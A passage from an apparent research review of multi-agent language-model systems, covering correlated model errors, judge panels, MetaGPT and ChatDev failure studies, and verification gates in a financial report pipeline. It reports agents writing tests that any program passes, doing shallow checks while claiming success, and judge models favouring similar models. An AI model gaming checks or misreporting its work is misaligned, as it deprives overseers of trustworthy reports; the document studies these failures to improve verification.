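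Coincident failures among the agents' versions were 3.7 times as common as expected if failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' versions. The ratio doesn't reflect how many versions fail on each input, so the lower figure doesn't mean the agents' versions were more independent. Twenty-one of the agents' versions failed at least once, and of the 210 possible pairs of these, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting therefore reduced the average number of failures by a factor of only about 3, compared with about 18 for the students. Even this overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad version produced more than half of all the agents' failures, and the others could usually outvote it.

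Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is enormous when the points are almost in line, even though a small circle would cover them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' models.

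Ron and colleagues call the reduction in failures strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. But more than half of the single versions never failed, so choosing a good version may help more than voting.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, after testing many more tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. The average share of fully correct solutions was 88%. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%.

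They also compared each gain with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Votes of three achieved 43% of that gain overall, 27% when all three solutions came from one model, and 44% when they came from at least two. All 12 models did better when grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. But the best mixed pair scored 97%, slightly below the 98% that its stronger member, GPT-OSS, scored on its own.

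Changing the instructions, by asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution, left its failures nearly as correlated as before. Agent workflows that use one model in every role and vary only the prompt may therefore also have correlated failures. The result may not carry over completely, though, because a reviewer's task differs more from a programmer's than these prompts did from one another.

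### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Research on multiple-choice questions suggests that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

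Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly known connection between them.

Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also inflate the figure, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. This could account for part of the figure's rise with accuracy.

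Accurate models also agree more often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer.

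The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend.

Similarity also affected how models judged one another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after a correction for the accuracy of the model they were judging. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

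For programs, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend. The stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, while the weaker models tended to fail on the same tests. On one problem, 254 solutions used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of these came from four models. The strongest models never made this mistake. Better models may stop making the simple errors that many models share, so the errors they still make are more individual.

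The two kinds of study also measure overlap differently. Kim and colleagues asked whether two wrong answers were the same, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs failed the same tests. A long program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so it is unclear whether overlap generally grows with capability. A team therefore cannot assume that two strong models will check each other well or badly on its own kind of work.

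### What a second judge or reviewer adds

Adding more judges quickly stops helping if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is approximately

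k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Five of them were worth almost 2, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems.

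On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge, which was not the same model each time, so a panel still protects against picking a bad one. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the items were chosen to include many that people disagree about, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

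Reviewing differs from voting because one reviewer can be enough to find an error. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the experiment's logs. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%.

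This gain is substantial, but the second model may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it differed from the first. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the most advanced of the outside reviewers, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. The percentages also leave out false alarms, which can only increase when a team combines two reviewers' findings.

Reviews by different models did overlap somewhat less. Both reviews caught 37–46% of the errors that either one found, compared with 52% for two reviews by the same model. But independence did not make up for a reviewer's weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different company, scored no higher than the model that had written the work.

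## Simulated software companies: MetaGPT, ChatDev and the study of their failures

Many agent teams consist of one model instructed to play different job roles, which does little to make its errors independent. Two of the earliest such teams, MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, each simulate a software company that takes a short request, such as "develop a Gomoku game", and returns a finished program.

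### MetaGPT: an assembly line of documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, set out to prevent "cascading hallucinations", which they blamed on simply chaining language models together. They compared free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message becomes distorted as people pass it on. Their agents therefore exchange documents in fixed formats:

1. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document.
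2. The architect lists the files, data structures and interfaces, and draws how the parts call one another.
3. The project manager divides the design into tasks.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The quality assurance engineer writes tests for it.

The agents publish these documents in a shared pool. Each agent reads only the kinds its role needs, and starts once all the documents it depends on are available. Hong and colleagues expected specialised agents to "verify intermediate results and reduce errors". In their first versions, however, the review overlooked some errors because the model hallucinated. They then had the engineer write and run tests on its own code and try up to three times to fix it. This raised scores on two sets of short programming problems, by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP. On seven larger tasks, the average number of corrections a person had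 to make fell from 2.25 to 0.83.

### ChatDev: conversations in pairs

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the conversation but limited it to two agents at a time. The work passes through design, coding and testing phases, each divided into subtasks in which one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. The roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Only the agreed solution moves on to the next phase, so later agents do not have to read the earlier discussions.

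ChatDev checks code in two steps. A reviewer reads the code and tells the programmer what to change, and then a tester runs the program and reports the errors. A subtask ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds, so the program can move on while the reviewer still has objections. To discourage guessing, the agent receiving instructions also asks for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers.

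Each paper compared the two systems and found its own better. Hong and colleagues scored how well the programs ran from 1 to 4, giving MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues reported that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The tasks and scoring differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about developers' tests of their own systems.

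### Removing roles and reviews

To measure what the roles contributed, Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT without some of them. They used only two tasks and did not vary whether the quality assurance engineer was included.

| Roles present | Corrections by a person | How well the code ran (1–4) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 1.0 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 6.5 | 2.0 | $1.06 |
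| Engineer, product manager, architect | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 3.5 | 2.0 | $1.25 |
| All four | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.39 |

The improvement is large, but each added role also brought another planning document. A single agent that wrote the same documents before coding might have done as well. Only a controlled comparison of team structures on the same tasks could separate the effect of the roles from that of the documents.

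Qian and colleagues stopped ChatDev after different stages. They counted a program as complete if it contained no placeholders for unwritten code. Their overall quality score multiplies the share of programs that are complete, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code resembles the request. The resemblance measure stayed near 0.80.

| Stopped after | Complete | Runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
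| Writing the code | 41.0% | 77.0% | 0.251 |
| Filling in missing code | 62.5% | 74.0% | 0.369 |
| Review | 57.5% | 81.0% | 0.372 |
| Testing | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.395 |

Most of the gain came from filling in missing code. After the review, more programs ran but fewer were complete, so the quality score hardly changed. The review seems to have fixed some parts of the programs and broken others.

Deleting the role descriptions from the prompts did the most damage. Quality fell to 0.221, and the share of programs that ran fell to 58%. The agents still worked in pairs and went through the same phases, but they no longer had the advice in the descriptions. Without a stated preference for graphical interfaces, the programmer wrote command-line programs, and without being described as careful, the reviewer gave vaguer comments. This shows that detailed instructions help, but it doesn't show that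 separate agents are needed to follow them.

### Fourteen ways to fail

None of ChatDev's measures tested whether a program did what the user asked. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had people judge this for 30 familiar programs, such as tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and chess. With GPT-4o in every role, ChatDev failed on 66.7% of them and MetaGPT on 60%. Four other multi-agent systems, tested on different tasks, failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time.

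To find out why, six experts read 150 traces, or complete records of runs, from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They started without a list of categories and developed one as they read. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

After three rounds, the annotators' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Like Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for full agreement. The annotators had settled many differences together by then, which probably raised the figure. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the categories.

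OpenAI's o1 model then used the resulting taxonomy, MAST, to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a comparison with human labels, it found 77% of the failures people had marked. About 17% of the failures it reported were ones people had not marked.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 1.5% |
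| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
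| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking nothing or only part | 8.2% |
| | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |

These are shares of the labelled failures, not of the runs, and they depend on which runs the researchers collected. MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, and more than half of those came from runs with fairly small open models.

By definition, only three of the failure modes require more than one agent: disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent. Together they make up about 4% of the failures. The rest can also happen to an agent working alone. Dividing the work may make them more common, but the data include no single agents for comparison.

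### Checks that were missing, shallow or wrong

Many of the checking agents that Cemri and colleagues studied looked only at whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, although their prompts asked for a thorough check. ChatDev's checks also seem shallow, since about 35% of the issues in its code reviews were methods not yet written, and the most common error in testing was a missing module. Checks like these catch unfinished programs but miss errors such as wrong rules in a finished game.

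In one MetaGPT trace, for example, the task was to implement chess. The coding agent wrote a function to list each piece's legal moves but included rules only for pawns. For every other piece, the function returned an empty list, below a comment to add more logic there. The pawn rules also mixed up the two colours' starting rows, so a white pawn could not move two squares on its first move.

The team then wrote tests for the other pieces. One moved a knight from b1 to c3, another moved a rook from a1 to a4, and similar tests covered the bishop, queen and king. Each test passed if the program accepted the move. All these moves were legal, so a program that accepted any move would pass every test. A test requiring the program to reject a diagonal rook move would have exposed such a program. The annotators recorded two failures in the trace, disobeying the task and checking incorrectly.

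An agent can also reject a correct answer when reviewing it. In a trace from a peer-review system, the question was how long a painter needs to finish 12 rooms if each takes 7 hours and 5 are already done. One agent answered 14 hours. It then reviewed another agent's correct answer of 49, agreed with the steps, but objected that the calculation should be 84 − 35 instead of 84 − (7 × 5), although the two are equal. It rated its confidence 10 out of 10 and kept its answer of 14.

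Explicit checking stages seem to matter. On 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o, the annotating model found 30 verification failures in ChatDev, which has separate review and testing phases, and 77 in MetaGPT. Poor checks also appeared in successful runs, which presumably had no serious errors for them to miss.

### Changing the prompts and the team

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two systems. In ChatDev, the chief product officer had sometimes ended the discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the prompts to let only the superior end a conversation and to have the tester look for edge cases specific to the task. A second version replaced the single pass through the phases with a loop, which ended when the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, or after a maximum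 number of rounds.

The other system was a maths team built with AG2, a framework for creating agents. The new prompt was more clearly organised and required step-by-step verification before the final answer. The new structure replaced the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion.

| Correct results | Original | New prompts | New structure |
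|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, same problems | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The paper's best-known result is ChatDev's gain of 15.6 percentage points on the small programs, which means 13 correct programs instead of 8. Even if the new structure also solved everything the old one had, five gains and no losses would be a fairly weak result, since a split that one-sided happens by chance about one time in 16. On HumanEval, the gain was about three problems out of 164.

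The AG2 figures are more reliable because the researchers repeated each test six times. With GPT-4o, the new prompt and the added verifier each brought a statistically significant improvement. With GPT-4, only the new prompt did, so adding a verifier was no better than giving the original pair clearer instructions. Some of the improvement from the new prompt may not be due to verification, because the prompt also told the agents what to answer when a problem lacked necessary information, as some of these problems do.

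### Design faults or weak models?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people organise the agents, and that better models alone will not remove them. Their repairs support the first claim, since the results improved with the same model. But the repaired ChatDev still failed on most of the small programs.

Their data also allow a rough comparison of the two causes. The table totals the failures o1 found in 100 runs, one for each of the same 100 programming tasks.

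| Model in every role | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 264 | 162 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not run | 204 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 293 | 213 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 801 | 580 |

MetaGPT had 27–39% fewer failures than ChatDev when both used the same model. CodeLlama had at least three times as many failures as GPT-4o when both were used in the same design, so using a very weak model affected the number of failures more than the choice between these two designs.

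The totals count all failures equally, though. With Qwen, 190 of ChatDev's 293 failures involved agents repeating steps or not recognising when to stop, which wastes time but need not spoil the program. Excluding these two failure modes leaves ChatDev with 103 failures and MetaGPT with 175, which reverses the ranking of the designs.

The simulated companies have done poorly in later comparisons. On *E2EDev* (2025), a benchmark of complete software projects, MetaGPT failed nearly all the tests even with strong models, because communication between its agents broke down. ChatDev's agents spent many turns on repetitive dialogue. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that teams produced more complete programs than single agents, but the single agents' programs ran more reliably.

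### The same labels on newer models

The original tests of MetaGPT and ChatDev used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, as *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) points out. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) returned to the problem of ChatDev's executive agents overstepping their roles, but it did not use stronger models, only ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

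Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the MAST labels to newer models, using 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checking was the best predictor of failure for all three. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped without confirming them. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it lets the agent finish.

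Working with a second agent can also cause failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common errors were incorrect checking and ignoring the other agent's input. Ignored input had made up only 1.9% of the failures in the original data. It was a particular problem on software tasks when the agent did not decide when to consult the stronger model.

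MAST also leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% of them were of types that matched none of MAST's 14 modes. Wang and colleagues found one such type of failure in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator. The model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

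## A four-agent financial report pipeline with checks at each handoff

Failure labels like MAST's describe a run after it has gone wrong, when it is often unclear where the error began. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known error and following it through the workflow. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) does this with four agents that write financial reports. As in the heat pump example, the agents are a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer.

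### One wrong figure from source to report

The researcher extracts figures from company filings. The analyst computes growth rates and ratios from the researcher's output alone, and the writer summarizes the results in 300 to 500 words. The reviewer doesn't have the filings, so it can check the text only for internal consistency. Each agent receives plain text from the one before it, with no record of where the numbers came from.

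Singh and Pawar use Boeing's cost of goods sold to illustrate the problem. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to compute a rise of 8.3% over the previous year. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text as sound analysis. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies that the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would be a fall of about 4%.

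Singh and Pawar's experiments used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions and answers about company filings. After the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered amounts by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

Two checkers then examined every agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the correct figures. The other was a number matcher, an ordinary program that compared the numbers in the text with the benchmark's answers and evidence, and with the researcher's output from before the change.

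| Errors found in the output of | GPT-4o | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. The reviewer mostly edited the text, so its step made little difference. Both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors in the final reports.

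These percentages are shares of all the planted errors, including any that had already dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, almost 40% of the wrong numbers no longer appeared in the final report. Part of the decline may therefore be due to agents leaving numbers out rather than errors becoming harder to see.

Without the filings, a model can judge only whether a number is plausible. Four other models saw only the researcher's output and found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. They found changed percentages more easily than changed dollar amounts, which often still looked reasonable for a large company. The rates count only planted errors, so a model that flagged every number would score 100%. A stronger model may judge plausibility better, but it still can't tell which of two plausible figures is in a filing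 it hasn't seen.

### Gates compared with an end check

Singh and Pawar then rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it with no check, with an end check after the reviewer, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs. The end check and the gates matched numbers in the same way, with a tolerance of 2%. When a gate found a wrong number, it marked the number as refuted and told the next agent to use the corrected figure.

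| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted numbers still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The improvement with gates is large, but it is measured only by whether the planted number appears in the report. A report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would presumably count as free of the error.

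The gates added about 0.9 seconds per report, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct number, so they easily meet the break-even condition. Repair was the weak point. In 87 of the 266 cases, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent didn't supply the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps. The scoring model judged consistency without knowing the true figures, so a fluent report about an invented number could score higher than an accurate report with a gap.

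It is hard to say how much the gates lowered report quality. Reports with gates scored 0.51 below those with the end check, but only 0.23 below those with no check. An end check that changes nothing should not affect quality, so the 0.28 difference between the end check and no check is presumably random variation between runs, like the difference of 2.3 percentage points in surviving errors.

Other agents also find more errors than they repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The errors their own checks reported were real about 93% of the time, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to the point just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, they judged that the fault was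 in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

### How much of the gain came from timing

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, because the gates and the end check used the same tool. But the checks also differed in whether an error could be corrected. Another agent could still correct a number after a gate, while the end check could only report the error because no agent came after it. A fairer comparison, which Singh and Pawar did not try, would send the finished report back for correction with the same reference values, or use gates that record errors without reporting them.

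In the first experiment, the matcher still recognised 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output. If an agent had corrected all of these in a final check, at most 32.9% would have remained. That would achieve at least 60% of the improvement from 58.4% to 16.2%. This is only a rough estimate, because actual repairs would be less complete and the two experiments used different models and tolerances. Early checks probably still have an advantage, since the matcher found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's output, before any later work depended on them.

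The gates also depended on reference values that a real workflow might not have. The benchmark came with correct answers, but a company would have to extract them from the filings, which is the researcher agent's job. In the first experiment, the matcher compared the researcher's output with a version from before its mistake, which no company could do. A gate could look up each number in the filing, but it might pick the wrong year or line.

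A number can also match its source and still be wrong for the purpose. A number matcher would let through the forecast in the heat pump example.

### Why three gates caught little more than one

The gate after the researcher caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the one after the analyst 51.7%, and the one after the writer 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped to predict how many errors get past all three:

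0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

Three independent gates with these rates would therefore catch about 89% of the errors. The actual gates caught 76.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate alone. About 85 errors got past the first gate, and the other two caught about 5 of them, where independent gates would have caught about 48.

The formula predicts that 10.6% of planted errors will escape every gate, but 23.1% did, more than twice the prediction. Singh and Pawar instead compare the prediction with the 16.2% of planted numbers still in the final reports, and they attribute the gap to reformatted and rounded numbers. The 16.2% leaves out errors that escaped every gate and then happened to drop out of the text.

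This is probably because all three gates ran the same program against the same references, so they tended to miss the same errors. If one gate failed to match a number because the units differed, the next would usually fail too. The gate after the analyst seems to have mainly found errors that the first gate had already reported but the analyst had not removed.

The same figures cast doubt on another of the paper's claims, that nearly 90% of errors cannot be recovered once they are in the writer's prose. Earlier corrections and omissions had left only 24.6% of the planted numbers in the text by that point, and the last gate found 10.7% of the original total, or more than two fifths of what remained. In the first experiment, which had no gates, the matcher found 65.0% of the errors in the writer's output.

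Singh and Pawar advise designers to invest in the first gate, and they consider the last one hard to justify. The first gate detected nearly everything that any gate detected, but its warnings often had no immediate effect. After it, 70.2% of the wrong numbers were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. After the next gate, the share fell to 24.6% in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without gates. The agents may have needed a second warning, but the experiment did not include a run with only the first gate, which would settle this.

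*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) also includes independence, in this case between the agents' recoveries, as one of four conditions under which it proves that guarantees for separate agents combine into a guarantee for the whole workflow.

### What a gate can check without a model

Even without a list of correct answers, an ordinary program can check a handoff against a contract, a written set of rules for what one agent may pass to the next. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes such a system. It checks the handoff's form, such as whether all required fields are present. It also checks whether the values are permitted and whether facts such as a customer's identity stay the same from one handoff to the next.

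In a demonstration, a pricing agent grants a 40% discount although the customer's contract allows only 10%. The handoff is correctly formatted and the arithmetic is correct, so without a contract check the next agent issues the invoice. Maat stops the handoff because the discount exceeds the limit. In other tests, it catches a product with three different prices on three marketplaces and an insurance payout of €1,310 where the policy allows €810.

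A false statement passes if it breaks no rule. For the heat pump report, a contract could require every figure to carry a source and the label "measured" or "forecast". It would stop a figure with no label but not one with the wrong label. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out the same limit but found such checks useful for a small model that answers questions by searching. In their pilot study of only five questions, checks in ordinary code made eight of the nine corrections, at no extra model cost.

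Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted errors in the data. The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved results in all six. Elina later found that the scoring programs for three of them gave a full score to any run that Maat had stopped early, even if the agents' work was correct. In the second version, Elina withdrew the claim and classified all 94 halts: 45 stopped the planted error, 13 stopped another real defect, one stopped a case that an agent rightly could not decide, and 35 were false alarms.

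The corrected scores depend on how one treats 39 halts that could not be traced to a verified defect during scoring, including nearly all the false alarms. The table shows the change in the average score compared with the same workflow without Maat.

| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Score change, leaving out untraced halts | Score change, counting them as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to invoice | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
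| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Analysis of business processes | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance claims | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

Leaving out the untraced halts makes Maat look better than it is, because it removes most of the runs in which Maat did harm. Counting those halts as failed work may be too harsh, since a person could restart a correct run with some extra effort. If they are counted as failed work, four of the six workflows did better without gates.

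All the false alarms came from faults in Maat or its settings. In 22 cases, a setting left over from earlier trials had switched it to its strictest level, which required a source for every value, and it missed the sources that the agents had supplied in a different place. In eight cases it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing information. In four it rejected a correct refusal to pay an insurance claim because the contract called for a payout. A program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, but this also makes the fault easier to find. Elina has repaired these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet run the workflows again. The paper recommends that a new contract only issue warnings at first, so people can see what it would have stopped.

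A contract can also have too few rules. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. At 82% of them, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers considered necessary. The coding agent CodeWhale, for example, ran a model's reply as a program whenever the reply contained a block marked as code, without checking whether anyone had approved running it.

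Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of rule. A developer can state a rule in the prompt, have the program check it, or make it impossible to break, for example by withholding a tool from the model. Of the rules that applied to the prompt, 67% were only requests to the model. The researchers investigated 60 ways missing rules might cause harm and triggered 38 of them in running systems. A small change to the code stopped all 38. Language models drew up the list of requirements and people reviewed it, so some projects may not need everything on it.

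When the correct answer is unknown, a gate can still require evidence. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025), a research agent's claim reaches the report only if it cites a recorded experiment that finished and left the required files. The rate of false claims fell from 100% without gates to 25% with one gate and 0% with two. Wang and colleagues judged that a rule against storing claims without a source would have been the most direct remedy for 20 of the 95 failures they examined, more than any other control. They did not rerun the failures with such a rule, and the rule would not stop an agent from misreading a real source.

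### Predicting where errors will spread

Each gate can raise false alarms, so it would help to know in advance which agents pass errors on. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a method called REPA to predict this. It has three steps:

1. Run the same question twice, once as usual and once with a planted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, invented content, departures from the sources and irrelevance.
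2. For each agent, estimate how changes in the outputs of earlier agents combine into a change in its input, and how much of that change reaches its own output.
3. Combine these estimates along every path through the workflow, and add up the paths that lead to the final answer.

If f lists the changes an agent receives, its input changes by Af and its output by MAf, where the matrices A and M hold the estimates from the second step. With a single score, A and M would be plain numbers. For example, if an analyst passes on 80% of a change and a writer passes on 50%, the chain passes on 40%. REPA multiplies the measured responses of the agents along the chain, whereas Singh and Pawar multiplied the rates at which errors escaped their gates. REPA also covers workflows that branch.

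Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six team structures, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA predicts how strongly an error will affect the final output from the measured change where the error enters, without using the later agents' outputs. Its ranking of the test conditions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean the same order. Estimating the final change directly from the planted one, ignoring the agents in between, gave a correlation of only 0.47.

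REPA was much less accurate about the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, only slightly lower than the direct estimate's 0.25 to 0.26. A designer could use it to compare two arrangements, but not to calculate how many errors will get through. The model that scored the changes received information about the planted error, with an instruction to ignore it. That information may have influenced the measurements.

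When an error reached all the agents that read the shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. This suggests first checking the material that many agents rely on. In the financial pipeline, that is the researcher's output, because no later agent sees the filings.

A variant of REPA looks for the agent that caused a failure. It measures how much each agent's work has deteriorated, subtracts the part due to earlier agents, and picks the agent with the largest remainder. Yu and colleagues disabled some agents so that they returned only a placeholder, then restored the original instructions of only the agent that REPA picked. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of the intact teams. But a placeholder is an unusually obvious fault, and the method needs a healthy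 run on the same question for comparison, which users would rarely have.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study where to place correcting agents. Placing a fixed number of them one at a time, each where it helps most, gives a result at least 63% as good as the best possible placement by the model's measure of coherence. In the same model, strong corrections that arrive late can make a group of agents less stable. The paper's tests on factual questions were inconclusive.

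Yu and colleagues also used REPA's estimates to decide which agent should receive retrieved evidence, this time without planting errors. Giving relevant passages to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no passages and used 16% more tokens. It was also more accurate and used fewer tokens than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow. Giving them to every agent used 65–80% more tokens than giving them to one. Accuracy was 2 points higher with the 9-billion-parameter model, higher by a wider margin with the 14-billion one, and 4 points lower with the 122-billion one. The researchers didn't try giving the passages to one agent picked at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from REPA's choice and how much from the passages.

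## A million-step puzzle solved by voting on every step

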